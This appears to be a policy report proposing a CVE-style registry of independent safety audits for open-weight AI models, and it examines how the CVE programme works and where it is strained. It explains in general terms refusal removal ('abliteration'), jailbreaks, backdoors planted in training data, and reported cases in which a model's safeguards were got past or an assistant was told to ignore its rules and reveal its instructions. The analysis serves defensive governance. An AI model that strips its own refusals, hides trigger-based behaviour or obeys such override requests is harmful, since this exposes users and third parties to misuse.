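# Third-Party Safety Audits and a CVE-Style Registry for Open-Weight AI Models

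## Open-weight models, audits and registries: the basic ideas

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A company that takes such a model from a sharing platform and builds it into a product may want to know whether anyone independent of the developer has tested it for safety, but there is currently no single place to look that up. One possible remedy is a public registry where independent auditors file safety reports on these models. It would resemble the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own identifier. Some reports might also support a certificate.

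Many other companies are in the same position. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) says that lower costs, privacy and control are drawing firms to open-weight models, and that many of those firms do nothing about the risks. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Downloading a model doesn't create a customer relationship, so the company may have nobody to ask.

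A buyer would probably start at the model's page on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The page has a model card, which is the author's own account of the model, and perhaps some benchmark scores. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* explains the badges that mark scores as verified, community-provided or tied to a leaderboard. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes the launch of Community Evals, a feature that lets outsiders contribute scores. But outsiders post each score as a request to the model's author, who can remove a disputed score by closing the request, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Developers thus have something close to a veto over unwelcome results on their own pages. Many benchmarks also measure only skill, and a buyer can't judge from a good mathematics score whether the model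 will help a stranger write malware.

### Weights, copies and safeguards

A language model computes its output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some open-weight models need specialised machines, while others run on a personal device.

People rarely use released weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve a model at one job or in one language. Quantisation compresses the weights by storing each with less precision, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware but loses some accuracy. Merging combines the weights of several models. Each of these produces a derivative, a modified copy of a released model, which can behave differently from the original in ways its maker never checked. A company that believes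 it is running a well-known model may be running a hobbyist's compressed version of it.

Developers commonly train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon. The refusal is a learned tendency in the weights, and there are two ways to defeat it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal without changing the weights, and it can work on closed models too. Refusal removal changes the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, which requires having the weights or some other way to change them. One common method is called abliteration. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release.

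Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards unintentionally. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing. The paper adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make deliberate attacks onerous.

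### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to them. It can check who its customers are and monitor their traffic for signs of misuse. It can also filter requests and answers, correct faults in the model, and withdraw it as a last resort. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

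Casper and colleagues compare that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, a model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. It could have published a better version, or made the old one harder to find by no longer distributing it, but copies on other people's machines would have kept working. A developer can also supply a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can trivially switch it off.

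A closed model can later become open. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. Between the two releases, the company could in principle still monitor the model's use and correct it. After the weights were released, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model on three simulated networks built for practising cyberattacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute's post of 8 December, puts the model's performance on a par with that of a closed Anthropic model from June. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in offensive cyber skill, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. An open-weight model, which can't be recalled once released, may therefore be able to do by winter what the best closed models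 can do in summer, so a registry's warning about it is most useful before the weights are released.

Open release also helps auditors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that anyone can examine an open system, whereas only a company's own staff can examine the inner workings of a closed one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that testers of open weights can tie their work to one version and let others reproduce it. Closed systems don't allow this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting their systems. A downloaded file doesn't change, so if the tester records its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, anyone can later confirm that they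 have the same file and run the test again.

However, the fingerprint identifies only that file. If someone quantises the model or changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches. The test result may still be a fair guide to the modified copy, but someone has to check. An open-weight audit can therefore stay valid for one file for an unusually long time and still cover only a small part of what people run.

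### Who tests, and what the testing produces

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel classify evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the developer. The developer does first-party evaluation itself, contractors do second-party evaluation for it, and researchers with no such contract do third-party evaluation. Longpre and Appel acknowledge grey areas, including auditors paid by the company they audit, as is normal in financial auditing. A registry that rejected all evaluators under contract to the developer would exclude these auditors. It seems more useful to ask who controls the work. A third party is then an evaluator that is neither the developer nor a contractor working to the developer's instructions, though payment can still bias an auditor's judgement.

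An audit is an independent examination of a model or developer against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. It may draw on both evaluation and verification. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it, such as giving a model a set of harmful requests and counting the refusals. They use "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's claim to have kept certain material out of the training data.

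Their own scheme focuses on closed-weight models, and they say that only part of it carries over to open ones. Much of the scheme deals with getting auditors access to things that companies keep private. Published weights remove some of that difficulty, but an auditor still needs the developer's cooperation to see the training data, the internal test results or the discussion that preceded the release.

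Three further terms describe what might happen to the results:

- A certificate is a statement by an authorised body that a specified model met a specified standard when tested.
- A registry is a public database that gives each model and each safety report a permanent identifier, so that a buyer, a journalist and a regulator can all be sure they are discussing the same thing.
- An incident database collects events, usually ones in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database is an example.

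A bill before the US House of Representatives would define an AI flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects (House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, 2026). Under this definition, a flaw exists whether or not anyone has acted maliciously or suffered harm. A tester can therefore report a flaw on the day a model is released, whereas an incident database can only record a problem after something has gone wrong. That delay matters for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights after release.

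### Publishing findings and vouching for a model

The registry would have two functions that are easy to confuse. It would publish what testers found, and it might also publish an authorised body's statement that a model met a standard.

Suppose an auditor tests one exact model file with a set of harmful requests, runs the same test on a copy altered so that it no longer refuses, and submits the results to a registry with the settings and the date. To publish the report, the registry's staff only need to establish who ran the test, on which file and by what method. If a contradictory report arrives a month later, they can publish it and keep both visible. Readers decide whether the result is good enough for them, and a hospital and a game studio may well decide differently.

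Certifying a model requires a written standard with a pass mark and a body with the authority to apply it. That body issues a certificate in its own name, and buyers rely on it without reading the evidence. The certificate falsely reassures them if the pass mark was too low or if they are running a modified copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem, the "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees more than the auditor's mandate covers.

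CVE publishes entries that each identify a known vulnerability, so a product with no entries is not necessarily secure. Nor would a model with no entries in a safety registry necessarily be safe, since auditors might have found no problems or might never have examined it. Evaluation Cards, a public collection of AI test results, addresses this by showing which results are missing. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, which sets out the collection's principles, promises never to fill in a missing score with an estimate and never to silently merge developers' results with outsiders'.

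A fair objection to stopping at publication is that few buyers can interpret a test report. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff for *Evaluation Cards*, and everyone on the policy side wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical detail. *Evaluation Cards* therefore provides plain-language summaries but deliberately gives no grades or pass marks. Putting summaries before grades seems right, because publication can begin with partial and even conflicting reports, whereas certification has to wait for a test good enough to justify a pass mark.

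### What exists in December 2026

No public registry yet combines independent safety audits, permanent identifiers and certificates for open-weight models, and no complete proposal for one appears to exist. Several of these elements are available in some form.

Evaluation Cards comes closest to the public record. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations on 5,816 models, both open and closed. It also maps the different names for a model to one stable identifier, which any registry would have to do. Its contents are benchmark scores, though, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs only one party had reported a result. On safety benchmarks that party was seldom the developer, so outsiders do test for safety, but they rarely repeat each other's tests. Reuel and colleagues could compare several organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and 94 of these showed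 a gap above their 5% threshold. A registry with a single report per model would hide such disagreements.

Governments also test open-weight models. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly examined an earlier Moonshot model for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That assessment and the December one are separate posts on separate government websites, and a buyer has to know they exist to find them. Developers' own testing is also limited. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families and found that only one met all four of its criteria.

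In July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting flaws found after release. A person who finds a flaw files one report, and the system identifies which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. FLARE-AI is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations have agreed to take reports directly. H.R. 9333 would direct NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, to set up a national database of AI flaws. Reporting to it would be voluntary.

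The partial proposals each cover a different piece:

- Manifund's *Open Source Model Safety Index*, a project pitch, would track how open-weight models lose their safeguards under fine-tuning, which its author says nobody does systematically.
- Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, wants safety tests that the public can replay, because outsiders cannot now confirm that the system an auditor tested is the one they are using.
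- *AI Model Registries* sets out a government-run register with fines for developers who fail to comply, but the evaluation results in it would be the developers' own.
- Snyk's *What’s Your Model Hiding?* (2025) previewed a "risk registry" for open models, run by a security company.

Certificates and binding rules are the biggest gap. No authorised body appears to certify a particular set of open weights against a safety standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for government safety institutes to lead the work on risk thresholds and documented test methods, which certification would first require. In the United States, the Trump administration has arranged a voluntary safety review of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review exempts open-weight models from American companies and that the White House has no plans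 to publish the framework. The decision to release an open-weight model rests on its developer's own judgement, as Özcan and colleagues complain.

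## How the CVE system works and where it is strained

CVE gives software vulnerabilities shared identifiers. Without them, two security tools could list the same vulnerability under different labels, and a customer couldn't tell whether there was one problem or two. MITRE, an American non-profit, launched the programme in 1999 with federal sponsorship. The list has grown from 321 entries that year to more than 300,000 today (Rijo, *CVE*, 2026).

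### One flaw, from private report to patch

The Log4Shell flaw went through every stage of the system. It was in Log4j, a free Java logging library maintained by volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation. If a log message contained text in a certain format, the library would contact an address in that text and could run code from that address. An attacker only had to get a vulnerable program to log such text, for example by typing it into a login form.

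Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported the Log4j vulnerability to Apache on 24 November 2021. Apache is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which means it may assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope, in this case its own projects. Two days after the report, Apache reserved CVE-2021-44228. A reserved identifier has no public details yet, but it gives the reporter and the developers a label to use in their messages while they work on a fix.

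Working attack code for the Log4j flaw appeared in public on 9 December, before most users had heard of the flaw. The next day, Apache released a fixed version and the CVE record came out. A CVE record lists the affected product and versions, describes the flaw, and links to a public reference such as the supplier's advisory. Sometimes people start using an identifier in public before its record is published. The CVE Program has a web form for reporting such cases.

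After a CVE record is published, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, "enrich" it with a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. They gave Log4Shell 10 out of 10 for severity. Companies that make vulnerability scanners turned the record into an automatic check. A scanner identifies the software on a company's machines, compares it with the affected versions, and lists the matches by CVE identifier. An administrator looks up the identifier, installs the fix and scans again.

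The hard part with Log4j was finding it, because so many other products included the library that a company could be running it without having chosen to install it. Each maker of an affected product had to publish its own advisory. The advisories all cited CVE-2021-44228, so a customer could search for the same identifier in every one.

### What a name gives that a score does not

The 10 came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack is difficult, whether it needs a login or some action by the victim, and how badly it could damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 3.1 of the formula turns the answers into one number for ease of attack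 and another for impact, which for Log4Shell were about 3.9 and 6.0. When an attack can do damage beyond the vulnerable component, as it could here, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result was above 10, the maximum, so the score was capped there.

Apache's first fix was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046. Apache initially scored its severity at 3.7, believing an attacker could only disrupt a service. Within days, researchers showed that an attacker could also run code, and Apache raised the score to 9.0. The identifier stayed the same, so an advisory written before the change and a scanner updated after it still referred to the same flaw.

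A CVSS base score also leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw. Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over the same period, so attackers exploited well under 1% of the vulnerabilities disclosed. On 28 September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency stopped its weekly bulletin of vulnerabilities and severity scores (CISA, 2026). It now wants federal agencies to set priorities by evidence of exploitation and exposure, and it refers readers to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

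None of this required anyone to rename a vulnerability. Because a CVE identifier doesn't include a severity grade, it can stay the same when grading methods change or people disagree about a grade. For the same reason, a model registry should probably keep a finding's identifier separate from any judgement of its severity.

### Who assigns the names

Several organisations share the work:

- The CVE Board votes on the programme's rules. In September 2026 its members included staff of Microsoft, Red Hat, GitHub, CrowdStrike, CISA and NIST, along with people who had no listed employer.
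- MITRE acts as the programme's secretariat. It also heads one of the hierarchies that supervise CNAs.
- CISA sponsors the programme and heads another hierarchy.
- CNAs assign identifiers and publish records, each within its own scope. Most are software suppliers, but some are researchers or national response teams.
- A CNA of last resort handles vulnerabilities that no other CNA covers. MITRE and CISA each have one for their own hierarchy.
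- The NVD, which belongs to NIST and not to the CVE programme, adds scores and product data after publication.

There are now about 500 CNAs. In September 2025 CISA put the number at more than 460, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. The program spreads the work this widely partly because no central office could examine tens of thousands of claims a year about products it had never seen, and partly because a product's developers know it better. Apache's developers, for example, can tell which versions of Log4j contain a fault much faster than an analyst at MITRE could.

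The drawback is that suppliers decide whether faults in their own products get a CVE identifier. MITRE explains that some use a "bug bar" and assign identifiers only to vulnerabilities above a chosen level of risk. A researcher who thinks a supplier has wrongly refused can take the dispute to the organisation that supervises the supplier. If that organisation is MITRE and it finds the dispute valid, it can tell its CNA of last resort to assign the identifier. The request then waits among all the others, without priority.

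Disputes more often start after publication, for example when a supplier with no security process of its own learns of a flaw from the public record and objects. A CNA can mark a contested record as disputed and leave it up, or reject an identifier that it should never have assigned. It doesn't reuse rejected identifiers.

As the CNA of last resort, MITRE mostly deals with small suppliers that aren't CNAs. It prefers the supplier to make the request, but accepts one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. The requester has to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw, and state a good-faith belief that it is real and new. MITRE then looks for reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists and checks that its essential details are public. It leaves negotiations over disclosure to the finder and the supplier. This limits the work on each case, but the records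 often lack detail. MITRE describes its approach as "breadth-first" and tends not to add severity scores or weakness categories, because an outsider needs a lot of time to work them out.

### One government's money

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the US government has always been CVE's only funder. In April 2025, MITRE's contract nearly expired with no replacement. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) recounts that some members of the CVE Board responded by announcing a new non-profit that could take over the catalogue. CISA then extended the contract at the last minute. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that the extension was for 11 months, to March 2026.

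The programme is still running under CISA's sponsorship, but some experts have asked whether another organisation should take over, given the agency's budget cuts. CISA is also losing experience. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's work on software flaws and sat on the CVE Board, was due to start a new job in November.

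People disagree about the remedy. CISA wants to keep the programme and argues that private operators would face conflicts of interest. DiMolfetta reports in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) that in June 2026 supporters of the agency's role were planning an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would write that role into law. Such a law would make it harder for CISA to abandon the programme but wouldn't necessarily fund it, because Congress normally appropriates money separately. The Institute for Security and Technology instead wants other governments to share the cost in return for more inclusive and transparent governance.

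GCVE, the Global CVE Allocation System, is a decentralised alternative to CVE. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, launched it in 2025. Each participating organisation gets its own number and can then issue identifiers under its own policy, without requesting a block of them. GCVE keeps a public directory of organisations and their numbers. It reserves the number 0 for existing CVE entries, so Log4Shell becomes GCVE-0-2021-44228 and older references remain usable.

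If one participant in GCVE lost its funding, the others could keep issuing identifiers. Coordination is weaker, though, because two organisations can unknowingly assign separate identifiers to the same flaw, and nobody has the authority to make either withdraw its own. CVE has that authority, but the whole system can fail at once. GCVE's compatibility with CVE suggests that a registry can have a central catalogue and still use identifiers that would work if the catalogue were lost.

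### The flood of 2026

CNAs published about 48,000 records in 2025, and forecasters underestimated the increase in 2026. FIRST's median forecast was 59,427 in February, and it raised its estimate to about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). The count had passed 67,000 by 18 September, when another forecast put the year's total at 96,000. By 18 November it had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that this was more than double the 2025 figure, with five weeks of the year left.

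FIRST's researchers attribute the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, including the use of AI, so it doesn't mean that software has become twice as bad. At an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security argued that a longer catalogue is not a catastrophe, because CVE exists to solve a naming problem and more organisations now report what they find. That seems right about risk, because attackers use so few of the entries, but a longer catalogue still means more work for the people who process them.

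Participants in the forum complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and flaws that an AI system had made up. Stig Palmquist, who works on the security of Perl's public software archive, said the length of AI-written reports makes real findings harder to pick out. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies finding a flaw internally and then receiving reports of it from outsiders months later. Tools are also finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear which CNA is responsible. Daniel Larson of CISA said overloaded suppliers struggle to confirm findings in time, so a CNA of last resort may have to decide with incomplete technical information.

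Submissions to NIST's NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were a third higher than a year before (Mascellino, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, 2026). NIST no longer tries to enrich every record and now concentrates on those it considers priorities. In August it asked the public how to modernise the database (Edwards, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*, 2026). A flaw in an obscure product can now go through MITRE's CNA of last resort and then the NVD without anyone giving it a score or a category. CISA hopes to fill some of the gap by letting more organisations add data to records that others have published.

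Another worry is that some CNAs put several distinct vulnerabilities under one identifier. A company then can't record that it has fixed only some of them, and a single score has to cover them all. Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, treats this as a basic problem for any vulnerability database, which can't count its entries without a clear policy on what makes each one unique. The programme's rules already said that each vulnerability "should" have its own identifier. On 2 September the Board planned a vote on changing "should" to "must" (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). It also asked for a formal procedure for CNAs that break the rules, starting with a notice and retraining and ending with possible removal.

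CISA published its own reform plan later that month, covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. It proposes possible measures of success, such as the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often CNAs have to correct records after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines. In November, O'Flaherty (2026) was still explaining the plan to businesses in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. So far the plan is a statement of aims and hasn't changed what a CNA must do.

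Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, collected sceptical reactions. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said that CISA could already calculate many of the proposed measures but doesn't publish them. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, said he supported everything in the plan, and also "the flag, motherhood and apple pie", but complained that it does nothing about the large and growing share of new records with no machine-readable name for the affected software. This may be the most serious fault on the list, because a scanner can't match a record to a machine unless the record identifies the product in a form that software can read. The NVD's analysts used to add that information.

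### Letting AI companies assign identifiers

The leading AI companies can now find vulnerabilities faster than existing CNAs can process them. The programme's response is a six-month trial, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, in which some of these companies would become CNAs for flaws that their models find in other people's software. (Whether a model's own unsafe behaviour can have a CVE identifier is a separate question.)

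A participating AI company must have a person validate each finding and must provide reproducible evidence. Before assigning an identifier, it must check whether another CNA should do so. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company may not assign one. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company should work with that CNA. Otherwise, it contacts the supplier, which can choose a CNA. If no other CNA has assigned an identifier and published a record after 72 hours, the AI company can do both itself.

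Seventy-two hours is little time for a busy volunteer, but the companies must notify suppliers before going public and keep a documented disclosure process for flaws of medium or high severity. They must also leave out flaws that matter only in unsupported or unrealistic installations, which should limit the number of trivial records. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that on 19 August the Board discussed the pilot, confirmed that the ordinary CNA rules still apply, and asked a small group to look at duplicates, scope and credit. When the pilot ends, the programme will decide whether to extend, change or drop it.

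### What a model registry could borrow

CVE is good at identifying flaws but much worse at identifying the products that have them. A registry of safety reports would need to do both from the start, because a finding about "Qwen" or "Kimi" is of little use to someone running a particular compressed copy. Open weights make part of this easy, since the registry could reject any report that doesn't include the tested file's hash. The NVD's experience suggests that a central team can fill in such details later only while the volume of reports is low.

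The registry would also need its own version of the one-vulnerability rule before it accepts its first report. If a single jailbreak works on a model and twelve of its derivatives, auditors could count it as one flaw or thirteen. Either answer could work, but if auditors choose differently, nobody can count the flaws or tell which reports confirm each other.

Spreading the work among many organisations seems worth copying, but CVE's preference for the supplier suits models less well. It makes sense for software because the supplier knows the code and usually has to write the patch. A model's developer has less to offer an auditor who already has the weights, and it has an interest in keeping bad results out. On Hugging Face, as described earlier, developers can already close outsiders' scores on their own pages. The pilot's 72-hour rule is a better template because the developer hears first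 and can respond, but can't block publication by staying silent. Auditors would still need supervision, as CNAs do, including a process for handling disputes and a way to remove those who keep filing bad reports.

Stable funding matters more for a registry than for most projects because issuing a permanent identifier commits the registry to keeping the record available for years. A registry on a two-year grant can't credibly make that commitment alone. It could limit the damage if its funding ended by letting others copy the whole database and by using identifiers that don't depend on one organisation's website, much as GCVE does. Quality control will also cost money. If AI can fill maintainers' inboxes with invented vulnerabilities, it can also fill a model registry's with invented safety failures. Requiring reports to include the exact prompts and settings would help, because the registry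 could then have each test rerun before accepting the report.

CVE also relies on users wanting flaws fixed, which a model registry often can't count on. The administrator who found Log4j on a server wanted to get rid of the flaw, and the identifier led to a fix. A company that learns its chosen model gives dangerous answers may likewise pick another. But someone who downloads an "uncensored" copy wants the model without its refusals, and could use a public record of which models lose them most easily to choose one.

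## Whether unsafe model behaviour counts as a vulnerability

Before a CNA can assign a CVE identifier to a reported behaviour, it has to decide that the behaviour is a vulnerability. This is usually easy with software, since no developer intends a logging library to run an attacker's code. It's harder with a model, because a model that answers a dangerous question may be doing what its developer or the person running it intended.

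The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two ways. One is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading secrets, altering data or taking a service offline. The other is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". An older CVE definition, on NVD's *Vulnerabilities* page, places the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)". That wording gave CNAs a reason to leave models out, because weights are numbers. The current wording gives no such reason, and CNAs may not base the decision to assign an identifier solely on a product's use of AI.

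A model can therefore have a CVE in principle. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability resembles the definition of an AI flaw in H.R. 9333, except that the bill also covers violations of safety policies. This difference matters because the programme tells CNAs not to count behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability.

### Four cases

Some model files can contain code as well as weights. Opening a file in Python's pickle format, for instance, may run whatever code the file's author put there. Suppose someone uploads a model file that installs spyware when loaded. CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so the spyware gets no identifier. But if the loading software was supposed to open such files safely, it has an ordinary vulnerability that its supplier can patch. This case is fairly easy to classify and has little to do with how the model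 behaves.

It is less clear whether a backdoor planted in training counts as a vulnerability. An attacker adds samples to the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. CNAs may count a product that someone has modified to become malicious. This fits a well-known model that an outsider has poisoned and uploaded again, but it fits less well if the developer planted the backdoor from the start. Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE identifier, but the rules don't settle whether the weights a derivative model inherits are shared code. Later fine-tuning may also have removed the backdoor from some derivatives.

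A jailbreak that works on many models would probably not qualify as a vulnerability. The attacker gets text that the developer wanted the model to withhold, but doesn't gain access to anyone's computer. In August the programme also clarified that a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. The rule doesn't mention refusals, but it seems to cover them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

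There is some room to argue that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. A CNA might call a refusal fundamentally ineffective if adding one word to the prompt defeats it, and a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning an identifier. It would then have to decide how many vulnerabilities the jailbreak counts as. Separately trained models don't share weights, so the rules might require an identifier for each model, even though users would think of the jailbreak as one trick.

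A model that helps with exploit development without refusing is the weakest candidate for a vulnerability. The user hasn't bypassed any safeguard, and any attack would exploit a flaw in another product, which can have its own CVE entry for that flaw. Security professionals also need exploits for authorised testing. Anthropic classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and aims to block it in Claude Fable 5, but another developer could reasonably allow it.

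Whether unsafe behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends heavily on what people expect of the model, as an episode in June 2026 shows. Amazon researchers had reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws and write exploit code. The US government treated this as a safeguard failure and responded with export controls. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests then found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the same demonstrations.

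### NVIDIA's argument for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that almost no model should receive a CVE. It compares a model to a database under SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into an input such as a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the commands on. In NVIDIA's view, a model likewise only computes outputs from inputs. NVIDIA would assign CVEs to the frameworks that load and run the weights, or to the applications built around them, because those contain code that someone can patch.

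NVIDIA proposes two tests for a suggested model CVE:

- **Failure:** has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- **Uniqueness:** is the issue specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks unsafe model behaviour almost never counts as a vulnerability. People can copy a model's behaviour by querying it many times, extract pieces of its training data, or steer it with hostile prompts, but NVIDIA regards these as properties of machine learning in general. It makes an exception for deliberate poisoning, which can put a reproducible backdoor in a particular weight file. Even then, the company often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where the data and weights came from.

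NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models not receiving vulnerability records, because it sells chips that many people use to run them and publishes open models of its own. But it also makes software for running models, and under its argument some records would be assigned to such software.

The uniqueness test is useful because it checks whether an entry would help anyone. The failure test is much weaker. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is still applying its parameters as trained, but so is a poisoned model when its trigger appears in the input. The exception for poisoned weights must therefore rest on uniqueness, and some weak refusals could pass that test too. If one model complies after a refused request is rephrased once, and a similar model keeps refusing, the weakness is specific to the first model and a buyer can choose the other.

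NVIDIA's remedy also works only if whoever runs the application wants to prevent misuse, and someone who runs an open-weight model to write malware won't install a filter. NVIDIA may be right that a CVE wouldn't help in this case, but its remedy wouldn't either.

### What CNAs do now

The CVE Program was working on a position by January 2025. By October, its AI Working Group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. The draft covered issues such as bugs in loading model files and prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model overrides its instructions. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, much as NVIDIA argues. The CVE Program had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it appears not to have released a final version since.

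*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. It classified about 1.05% as traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain and only about 0.52% as involving attacks on AI itself.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts vulnerabilities by type. Its class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, is called *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. According to CWE's guidance, jailbreaking may have a different root cause and so need a different class. By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427. At least one of these citations seems to be a mistake, since the record concerns a library call in an IBM operating system.

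A CVE record from November describes a vulnerability that depended partly on which model an AI agent was running. Kiro Web, an Amazon coding service, mishandled some content that the agent repeated back to the user, and an attacker could use this to run commands in a customer's hosted workspace. According to the description, this could happen with agents running specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-coder-next, but the record lists only Kiro Web as affected. That was sensible because Amazon fixed the service, but a company using GLM-5 in its own coding tool wouldn't find the record by searching for affected versions of GLM-5.

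In another record, the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE because a logged-in user of REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, could tell its assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. Anthropic publishes the equivalent instructions for Claude and doesn't try to stop people extracting them. Whether this behaviour counts as a vulnerability can therefore depend on what the owner meant to keep secret.

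OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its policy explicitly excludes model behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses are out of scope, and OpenAI asks people to report safety issues through other channels. Even for vulnerabilities in scope, it generally assigns identifiers only for software it distributes, not for faults on its own servers. OpenAI distributes the gpt-oss weights, so the server-side exclusion wouldn't apply to them, but a jailbreak of gpt-oss would still be excluded as model behaviour.

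### Judging a model by its stated intent

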